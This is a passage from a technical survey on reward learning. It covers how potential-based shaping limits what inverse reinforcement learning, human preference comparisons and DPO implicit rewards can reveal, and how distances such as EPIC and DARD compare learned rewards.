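The swap completely changes the expert's choices, but the pair still fails the test because in both environments the agent alternates between S and the other two states whatever it does. In the fourth row, the agent can enter A only by choosing a in S, and a bonus for A always comes with a discounted penalty for that choice.

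When only the discount factor changes, Rolland and colleagues showed that the test reduces to the exact condition under which a single expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward. S-A-B fails that condition, but their 100-square grid meets it. The grid also passed the test when the discount factor was the same in both environments and the level of random movement differed (0.2 and 0.4). They also drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35.

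No number of experts is enough to recover the reward fully if part of the state changes independently of the agent, as the weather does. A bonus for rainy days never affects a decision, so no behaviour can reveal or exclude it. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any such variable, even one whose probabilities differ between environments. In one of their examples, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. The matrix used to test whether the reward could be recovered had rank 552, and full recovery required 799.

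### Recovering only what the target needs

For transfer, the learner needs only those parts of the reward that affect decisions in the target environment. Failing to recover a bonus for rain, for example, does no harm if the agent cannot change the weather. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with two experts produces the right policy in a third environment if and only if watching a third expert there would not narrow down the reward. In other words, any change to the reward that counts as shaping in both source environments must also count as shaping in the target.

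The original and swapped versions of S-A-B meet this condition for any target in which the agent still alternates, such as one where exits lead to the wrong state 30% of the time. They do not meet it for a target in which the agent can stay in S, because the misleading rewards 0.9, 0 and −2 fit both experts' behavior.

The investment model meets this weaker condition. Rolland and colleagues used two firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the condition held for a third firm with a standard deviation of 0.6. They also tried a grid on which a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. After they had used four experts, each with a different distribution of wind directions, adding more revealed nothing new, and the recovered reward gave the right policy under other wind distributions. They conjecture that four were enough because the wind could blow in only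 a limited number of directions.

### How different the environments must be

A rank test gives a yes-or-no answer, which can mislead a learner with limited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example with two states, 0 and 1, and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero.

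Suppose a learner has the reward backwards, with −1 in state 1. In the first environment, this reward predicts the expert's behaviour perfectly because no action matters. In the second, with β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the backwards reward changes the probability of one choice by about half a percentage point, so the learner would need tens of thousands of recorded choices to notice the error. In a new environment that lets the agent remain in state 1, an agent trained on this reward leaves at every opportunity. Its true return starting from state 1, without the entropy bonus, is 5.26, compared with 10 for staying there.

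Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank with an angle. Their bound for a single expert uses the largest angle between the planes of shaping terms for two environments. With two experts, the second-smallest angle, θ₂, matters instead, since the smallest is always zero because all the planes contain the constant rewards. θ₂ is zero exactly when the pair fails the rank test. If it is small, some non-constant shaping in one environment is nearly indistinguishable from shaping in the other.

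Suppose the learned reward makes both experts' policies optimal to within ε̂. The loss in any environment whatsoever is then at most

ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the problem. The argument is geometric. Limited data place the true reward inside a thin strip around each plane, and two strips that cross at a narrow angle overlap in a long diamond. A learned reward can then be far from the true one while lying in both strips. For S-A-B and the version in which b means "stay", θ₂ is about 30 degrees. A pair with an angle of 3 degrees would have a bound about a hundred times larger for the same ε̂.

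The experiments tested this on a grid with two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per expert. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged actions.

The theorem shows what makes a pair of environments useful, but it is little help in estimating how much data a learner needs. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and cover the worst case.

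### Choosing where to watch the expert

Collecting demonstrations often takes more effort than changing the environment. A robotics laboratory can easily alter the weight of an object, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose from a fixed list which environment the expert demonstrates in next.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and ask how much each environment would reveal about the weights. Let u be a possible error in the weights. The information that an environment gives about u is

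(1/λ) × E[ (total advantage along a run, with u as the reward)² ].

The advantages are those of the expert's policy and exclude the entropy bonus. The information is zero if u amounts to shaping, because every action is then equally good under u, and large if u would change the expert's behaviour considerably.

The information gain of an environment is the largest ratio, over all errors u, of the information it would provide about u to the information already collected about u. The learner picks the environment with the largest gain. For example, after many demonstrations in the original and swapped versions of S-A-B, more demonstrations there would add little. A version with a "stay" action would show how S compares with A and B, so the learner would choose it. In their main experiments, Villin and colleagues used a variant that counts all the errors an environment would reveal, not only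 the one with the largest ratio.

Once the reward estimate is accurate enough, the loss in each environment is at most a constant times that environment's information gain times the remaining squared uncertainty. The environment with the largest gain is therefore the most informative to watch and also the one where the current reward might fail worst.

The information depends on the expert's policy, which the learner does not yet know. The theory therefore starts with a warm-up, during which the learner takes the environments in rotation. After that, the worst loss on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This result builds on *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls at this rate in a single environment. After the warm-up, the rate doesn't depend on the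 length of the list. If only one of 100 environments is informative, 99% of the demonstrations collected in rotation come from the other environments.

For an environment outside the list, Villin and colleagues split the bound on the loss into two parts:

loss ≤ (a part that shrinks with the number of demonstrations) + C × g⊥ × B².

Here B limits the size of the weights, C stands for factors that do not shrink with more data, and g⊥ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on errors that no environment on the list can reveal. The second part is a bias, so more demonstrations from the same environments do not reduce it. For example, a learner who has only the original and swapped versions of S-A-B cannot learn whether an agent should stay in S, however many demonstrations it collects. Choosing well among the listed environments reduces only the first part. Reducing the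 bias requires adding environments that reveal the missing errors.

### What active choice achieved

Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and the same three goals. The expert earned a reward for waiting at a goal, but in roughly a third of the mazes walls made every goal unreachable. A learner that actively chose its mazes from the start needed about 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that rotating through the mazes reached with 100. A learner that rotated for the first third of its demonstrations before choosing actively caught up after about 60.

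The active learner often picked unsolvable mazes. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the expert moves at random, which reveals that all ordinary squares give the same reward. A learner that saw only successful runs would have to infer this from small differences in the expert's choices.

A second experiment used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner received 100 demonstrations spread over ten deterministic environments. Villin and colleagues compared training sets in which all pairs of environments differed by similar angles with sets in which the angles varied widely. They then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments with random transitions. The table gives this loss, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

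| Method | Similar angles | Varied angles |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Rotation for a third of the budget, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
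| RIME, one policy imitating experts in many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active choice made little difference when the training environments were about equally informative, but it reduced the loss by 36% compared with rotation when some were more informative than others. The single-environment results also support the theory of shaping, since a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a policy copied from one in both kinds of training set. Learning a reward clearly helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

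The warm-up that the proofs require made the results slightly worse. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may cover all the informative environments early without a warm-up. They also tried choosing all the environments before seeing any demonstrations, which worked well in the random environments but did worse than rotation in the mazes.

### One expert and data from the target

Sometimes the learner has an expert in only one environment, the source, but can collect transitions without rewards in another, the target. Hao and colleagues study how to use both kinds of data. If the learner simply learns the reward from the source data and then finds the best policy for it in the target, any error left over from fitting the source equations passes directly into the target's reward.

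Their alternative solves both sets of equations together as a minimax problem, in which one group of functions represents candidate values and another is used to detect violations of the equations. If the candidate source values don't exactly satisfy their equation, the joint problem adjusts the target equation for the resulting error in the reward. To a first approximation, this cancels the error from the source. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain in both environments.

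Hao and colleagues tested the joint method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the mean squared error in the target's state values was 6.7, compared with 83.4 for the simpler procedure. The policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, and in this test the simpler procedure already chose nearly the same treatments.

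The method can separate reward from shaping only if the learner first specifies an anchor, such as what "no treatment" earns in each state. A correct anchor supplies the n missing numbers and so determines the whole reward, but if the anchor is wrong, the recovered reward still includes shaping. In S-A-B, suppose someone assumes that action a earns 0 in every state. The expert's behaviour then implies a reward of −1.8 for b in S and 0 everywhere else, and an agent trained on this reward keeps choosing a after the exits are swapped.

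### What these methods assume

Learning from several environments works only if the expert has the same state-action reward in all of them. The can-collecting robot does not meet this condition, because its average reward for searching falls when the battery wears out.

The expert must also adapt fully to each environment. Suppose an expert with the true S-A-B reward keeps choosing action a 86% of the time out of habit after the swap. The learner then solves x + 0.9y = 1.8 and x − 0.9y = 1.8, and infers that the expert values action a itself and does not care about A or B. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts whose behaviour fits a slightly wrong reward, but the bound then includes the expert's own loss, which more demonstrations do not remove.

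All the environments in the main experiments were small. Rolland and colleagues used up to 400 states, and the mazes had 49. Villin and colleagues also need the best policy for every environment on the list each time they update the reward, and their theory covers only rewards that are linear in known features. They suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but have not tested it.

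## Shaping in rewards learned from human comparisons and in language models

Demonstrations require an expert who can do the task, but many people can judge a performance that they could not give themselves. A developer can show someone two recordings of behaviour, ask which is better, and look for a reward that explains the answers. The usual model assumes that people prefer the recording with the higher return but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the returns are close:

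P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))).

G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and β sets how reliable the answers are.

### What comparisons reveal

An expert's choices depend on the average reward for each action, whereas a comparison can isolate a single outcome. The can-collecting robot earns 2 for searching if its battery lasts and −3 if the battery runs out. We can learn at most the average reward, 1.5, from an expert with the original battery. If people compare recordings of the two outcomes, we can infer the difference of 5 in reward from the share who choose the one where the battery lasts.

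Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour of every length, including an empty fragment with a return of 0, determine the reward for every possible move, leaving no ambiguity from shaping or S'-redistribution (Theorem 3.8). If people compare only whole runs, the comparisons don't determine the reward for moves that no run can reach, and they also allow shaping with any potential that has the same value in all starting states (Theorem 3.9).

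Two pairs of short recordings from the S-A-B environment show the difference. The table uses β = 1 and compares the true reward with the version shaped by a potential of 10 in B, which gives 9 for entering B and −11 for leaving it.

| Recordings compared | True returns | Shaped returns | Share preferring the first, true reward | Share preferring the first, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A; S to B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 9 | 50% | 0.01% |
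| S to A to S; S to B to S | 0.9 and −0.9 | 0.9 and −0.9 | 86% | 86% |

Shaping affects a recording's return only through the potentials at its start and end. The first two recordings end in states with different potentials, so comparing them reveals the shaping. The other two start and end in S, where the potential is zero, so the shaping cancels, as it does for whole runs from S. If some runs started in B, shaping would lower their returns by 10, and comparing them with runs from S would reveal it.

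Shaping that cannot be detected from whole runs can still do harm if the learner stores it in a state-action reward. The reward of 0.9 for a, −0.9 for b and zero in A and B fails after the exits are swapped, but comparisons of whole runs from S cannot rule it out. Comparisons of fragments do rule it out, but they contain no information about moves that were impossible during training, such as reaching B by action a. The learner therefore has to assume that the reward for a does not depend on where it leads.

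These theorems depend on people's mistakes, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one recording is than another. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. Someone who never makes mistakes ranks winning above the safe result and losing below it in both cases, so their answers do not show which action is better. With β = 1, a person would mistakenly prefer the safe result to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11. In principle, this difference shows which action is better, but no realistic set of answers would be large enough to measure it, and real mistakes may not follow the formula.

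### People who judge by regret

The table's first row describes a person who does not care whether a recording ends in A or B, because neither move has earned any reward yet. Most people would consider what happens next. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two recordings, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. If the first recording stops just before the impact, its summed reward is higher, but few people would prefer it.

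They proposed that people judge by regret, the return that the recorded actions gave up compared with the best available ones:

regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s,a)), summed over the recorded moves.

The regret of a trajectory segment is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. "Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" tested whether regret explains people's preferences, using a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two, depending on the road surface. Coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. People recruited online learned the rules, then compared pairs of three-move recordings. After removal of participants who had misunderstood the task, the dataset contained 1,812 answers from 50 people.

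The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Even the regret model's error is close to that of guessing, so much of the variation in people's answers remains unexplained.

The choice of model mattered more when Knox and colleagues learned rewards from the answers. With a first batch of 1,437 answers, the regret model led to a score of 0.999 and the summed-reward model to −12.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. That batch contained no recordings in which the game ended early. Adding a constant to every reward changes the returns of two equally long recordings by the same amount, so the answers could not determine this constant under the summed-reward model, even though it can change which policy is best in a game that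 ends. With the full set of answers, which included games that ended early, both models led to nearly optimal policies.

In 2023 Knox and colleagues examined what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward. Both models have the form

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(Σg over the first − Σg over the second))),

where g is the reward in one model and the optimal advantage in the other. The learner fits g and calls it a reward, although it is an advantage. In S-A-B, a person who judges by regret prefers the move to A over the move to B 86% of the time. The learner concludes that choosing b costs 1.80 and that A and B are equally good. This is the reward that keeps an agent choosing a after the swap.

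In an unchanged environment, an agent trained on the exact advantages as its reward still behaves optimally. If the advantages are estimated with errors, the agent may find a loop with a positive total reward and repeat it forever, or it may rush to end the task because every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues simulated regret-based answers in 90 small grid worlds. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the recordings (one or two moves) and whether the answers contained noise, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared an agent trained on the estimated advantage as a reward with one that picked the action with the highest estimate. The two agents' performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better.

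A learner that uses the regret model avoids this confusion, but the reward it learns may still contain shaping. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that unlimited regret-based comparisons identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, though the proof covers only the environment where people made the comparisons. Regret is a sum of advantages, which shaping and S'-redistribution do not change, so these comparisons leave the same ambiguity as an entropy-regularised expert's policy. People who look ahead give sensible answers about short recordings, but those answers depend on both the reward and where each action leads in the current environment.

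### Replies, turns and tools

Human comparisons are a standard source of rewards for language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and its scores serve as rewards for training the language model.

Within a reply, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This rule is the same for every prompt and user, so a given text and token always lead to the same next state, and a shaping term with the next state built into it is harmless. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards over a reply add up to −Φ(prompt), whatever the reply contains. *Length Value Model* (2026) suggests using predictions of a reply's length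 as such a potential, to give feedback on each token without changing which reply is best.

When a model holds a conversation or uses tools, the natural action is a whole message, and the next state includes the user's or tool's response. Suppose an assistant can search a company's documents, and people preferred replies that began with a search because it usually found the answer. A reward model that scores the message before the result arrives may reward the search itself. If the company later connects an outdated index, the search still gets the same score. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by defining potentials on the history before each of the agent's actions, so the shaping depends on what the environment returned.

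Knox and colleagues also point out that standard RLHF treats each reply as a complete task, equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero, even for chatbots whose replies affect the rest of the conversation. Ignoring later turns needs a justification if the learned score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, picking the reply with the highest score is correct because the score already includes the effect on later turns. However, that score reflects the effects people expected when they made the comparisons, with the users and tools they had in mind. Knox and colleagues suggest that a true reward might generalise better when the dynamics change. Learning one with the regret model would require re-estimating the optimal advantages each time training adjusts the reward, which is hard for tasks as complex as conversation.

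### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual RLHF objective for a prompt x and a reply y:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − λ × KL(π, π_ref).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's replies. Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight λ, which plays the same role here as in the entropy bonus. The best policy is

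π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) over all replies and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x).

The comparison model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, so the second term, λ log Z(x), cancels and remains undetermined. DPO can therefore adjust π directly until the first term, the implicit reward, fits people's answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

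The missing term is the value of the prompt, which is the highest score the objective allows for it. Suppose λ is 1 and the reference model gives equal probability to two possible replies, with rewards of 2 and 0. The trained model chooses the better reply 88% of the time, and the implicit rewards are 0.57 and −1.43. If the replies to another prompt have rewards of 5 and 3, the policy and the implicit rewards are the same, although both rewards are 3 higher. This makes no difference to a model that answers whatever prompt it receives, but it matters for an assistant whose reply influences the next question, because the implicit reward omits the difference in value between the questions.

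The logarithm also splits into a sum over tokens. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives the implicit reward of each token as

λ( log π(token | text so far) − log π_ref(token | text so far) ).

If a policy is optimal for some per-token reward, a token's implicit reward equals that per-token reward plus V(text with the token) − V(text so far). The difference in V is a shaping term with the value function as its potential. Comparisons of complete replies cannot separate the two parts, because they depend only on the total over each reply. Implicit rewards also change during training. *Se-DPO* reports that the ranking of tokens by implicit reward gradually approaches the final ranking, but that the top 20% of tokens at earlier stages only partly match the final top 20%.

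The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes implicit rewards because they depend on the model's own probabilities of generating each token. It describes an alternative that removes this dependence by training a separate model to estimate each token's action value. But an action value includes expected future rewards, so across turns it would still depend on the old users and tools. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) finds token-level implicit rewards noisy and prone to overfitting in long conversations, and combines them into one reward per turn.

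### Changed inputs and changed dynamics

Most tests of whether reward models generalise change the text that the model scores but not the transition rule. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which a small added layer computes from the language model's internal representation of the text. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better reply first.

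| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Replies reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

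The implicit reward was more sensitive to wording than the explicit reward, but did better when a model trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. In a smaller experiment, after training on four replies expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, both kinds of reward ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

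Razin and colleagues trace these failures to the way training changes the probabilities. Raising the probability of one wording takes probability away from others, including paraphrases. An explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation, in which paraphrases tend to be close together, so it tends to score them similarly. The undetermined prompt term cannot explain the failures, because it cancels whenever the two replies answer the same prompt. Razin and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a task that required finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, although the same model could not produce a single correct route.

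Other studies vary the prompts, the model that writes the replies, or the subject. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) trained implicit and explicit rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. It separately tested rewards on replies from different models. The implicit rewards did worse in both cases. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that implicit rewards lose up to 7% in accuracy on another model's replies.

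Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, have a similar problem with new subjects. *ContextPRM* (2025) attributes it to training on field-specific signs of correctness, and reports better results outside mathematics from training the model to judge whether each step follows from its context. Gains on new subjects can be small. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained specialist reward models in three domains and merged them into one, which scored 60.98% on chat, a domain outside its training, compared with 59.43% for the starting model and 58.14% for a model trained on all three domains at once.

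Tests on language-model agents come closer to a change of dynamics. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a predictor to tell agents' successful runs from failed ones. On runs by a model absent from the training data, it ranked a successful run above a failed one with probability 0.795 after training on one other model's runs and 0.835 after training on two. The probability was about 0.86 for models included in training. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor did no better than a version without this training. A new model changes the policy but not the tasks or tools, whereas a new benchmark can change the instructions, the tools and what counts as success all at once. The benchmark result does not show whether the predictor had learned the old dynamics or the new tasks were too unlike those in training.

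The delivery game gives a cleaner but much smaller test. Knox and colleagues took the rewards learned from people's comparisons and found the best policy for each in 100 other grids with different layouts but the same true reward. With some amounts of data, the summed-reward model failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as the regret model, but the overall differences were not statistically significant. The learned rewards were weighted sums of features such as coins, sheep and road surfaces, which left little room for shaping, a restriction that does not apply to a neural network that scores whole messages.

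## Measuring whether two rewards differ by more than shaping

A researcher who knows the true reward can test a learned one by training a new agent on it and measuring how much return the agent loses under the true reward. This takes a full training run, and a poor result may be due to the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. A good result applies only to the environment used for the test.

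Comparing the two rewards number by number needs no training, but the result can overstate or understate how differently they rank policies. Shaping the S-A-B reward with a potential of 10 in B changes the reward in B from −1 to −11 without changing how any two policies rank. The true reward multiplied by 0.001 never differs from its own negative by more than 0.002, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

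Two rewards that agree on the best policy can also stop agreeing when the environment's dynamics change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) constructs two rewards for a three-by-three grid that lead to the same route as long as every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, one of them favors a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4.

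### Standardise, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues' distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward by a standard version from which shaping has been removed. Let S and S' be two states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A a randomly drawn action. The standard version is

C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γE[r(s',A,S')] − E[r(s,A,S')] − γE[r(S,A,S')].

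We write m(s) for E[r(s,A,S')], the average reward for leaving s when the next state is random. The formula adds γm(s') − m(s) and subtracts a constant, so the correction is itself potential-based shaping, with m as the potential.

Adding shaping with a potential Φ changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential. The terms in Φ(s) and Φ(s') cancel, which leaves

γ²Φ̄ − γΦ̄ − γ(γΦ̄ − Φ̄) = 0.

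In a two-room example, the reward is 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, γ is 0.9, and the added shaping has a potential of 10 in room 2.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Standard version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 1 | −9 | −0.45 |
| Room 2 to room 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

With both rooms equally likely, m is 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2 for the true reward, and 4.5 and −4.5 for the shaped one. For the move from room 1 to room 2, the true reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the shaped reward gives 9 − 0.9 × 4.5 − 4.5 − 0 = 0.45.

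The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of moves, the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the correlation, and therefore does not change the distance.

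For a state-only reward, the standard version is γ times the reward of the state reached, minus a constant. The distance therefore depends only on the correlation between the two rewards over the states reached. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare hand-written rewards with scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description.

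### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues explain why a standard version exists. They represent states as points and possible moves as arrows between them. A potential Φ assigns a number to each point, and γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is the discounted change, or gradient, along each arrow. They also define the divergence at each state as the total reward on outgoing moves minus γ times the total on incoming moves, with weights if some moves should count more.

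Every reward on a finite graph can be split in exactly one way into a gradient and a part whose divergence is zero in every state. Shaping changes only the gradient, so among rewards that differ only by shaping, exactly one has zero divergence. Because the two parts are orthogonal, that reward also has the smallest sum of squares.

For the two rooms, with equal weights, the divergence-free version is −0.47, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.47 for the four moves in the table. Its squares add up to 0.45, compared with 0.81 for EPIC's standard version and 162 for the shaped reward. Both rules remove the shaping, but they give different members of the same family. The divergence-free version is more practical in that it uses only moves that the graph allows, whereas EPIC's averages require a reward for every pair of states.

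### Predicting return in an unseen maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze that Fu and colleagues had used, in which the wall moves between training and testing. They learned rewards by regression on labelled rewards, from comparisons of recordings, and with the state-only and state-action versions of AIRL. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, designed to make the EPIC distance misleading, which is higher near a false goal than at the real one.

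They calculated each reward's distance from the true one using moves from the training maze, then trained new agents in both mazes. The returns are means over nine runs. "Mixed moves" come partly from a random policy and partly from an expert.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
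| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes. It misordered the good ones in the unseen maze, where the one with the larger distance did better. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, so its rewards were adequate along the learner's own path but could not train an agent from scratch.

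Mirage shows how much the choice of moves affects the measured distance. Random exploration rarely reaches the false goal on the far side of the wall, so it gave a distance of only 0.02. The mixture visited the false goal often enough to reveal the difference.

The maze was a weak test of whether EPIC handles shaping. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the regression experiment and found that the learned reward contained little shaping, so even plain correlation gave a small distance. Gleave and colleagues ran a better test on a simpler task, in which an agent accelerates along a line, by comparing a sparse reward with a shaped copy. The EPIC distance between the two was less than 0.001, while correlating the returns of whole episodes gave a distance of 0.56, because shaping changes the return by an amount that depends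 on the random starting state.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on the lost return:

loss ≤ 16K × ‖r‖ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ),

where ‖r‖ measures the size of the true reward. The bound holds under any dynamics, but K must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of each move is at least the probability with which the two best policies make that move at any given time. If the coverage omits a move that they make in the new environment, no K is large enough.

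This condition matters for the state-action reward of 0.9 for a and −0.9 for b in S, which fails when someone swaps the exits. If the coverage includes only moves that were possible before the swap, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true S-A-B reward is exactly 0. If all conceivable moves count equally, the distance is 0.71. A small EPIC distance is therefore weak evidence of how two rewards compare in a new environment, unless the coverage includes the moves that become possible there.

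### Rewards for impossible moves

Wulfe and colleagues object that EPIC's averages pair every state with every other, so they include impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward learned from data has never been fitted to such moves, so its values for them are arbitrary.

A reward designed to isolate the problem equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and is random noise on impossible ones. In a game where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, agents trained on this reward did at least as well as agents trained on the true one, even though its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64.

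Their own distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the transition dynamics:

C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E[γr(s',A,S'') − r(s,A,S') − γr(S',A,S'')],

where S' follows s and S'' follows s'. Shaping still cancels, and the correlation step is the same as in EPIC. The noisy reward's DARD distance was 0.

On a simulated robot arm, DARD also ordered two learned rewards correctly where EPIC did not. These distances use moves from a random policy.

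| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The difference in DARD distance is small for such a large drop in return, so the distance is more useful for ranking rewards than for deciding whether one is good enough. DARD did badly in the point maze, where the regression reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward, compared with an EPIC distance of 0.015. All the available moves in the maze earn almost the same reward over one short time step, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. With time steps five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

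DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar, so it can miss differences between rewards that matter when the dynamics change. In the S-A-B environment, the state-only reward of 0.9 in S, 0 in A and −2 in B explains the expert's behaviour but makes an agent stay in S once b means "stay". Its DARD distance from the true reward is 0 under the original dynamics but 1, the maximum, under the new dynamics for an agent that starts in S. EPIC with equal weight on all moves gives a distance of 0.40 without using either set of dynamics.

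Which distance is better depends on what might change in the environment. If a robot will never be able to teleport, the reward for teleporting is irrelevant, and any difference EPIC measures there is a false alarm. If a door may open between two rooms, it matters that the learned reward for passing through it was never fitted. Even when the dynamics do not change, an inaccurate model of them can hide a difference between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions, which may make two rewards that disagree only about collisions look equivalent.

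### Distances with bounds in both directions

EPIC and DARD remove shaping and scale but not S'-redistribution, which also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a given environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that remove all three, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, calculate its value function V under the reward in question, and set

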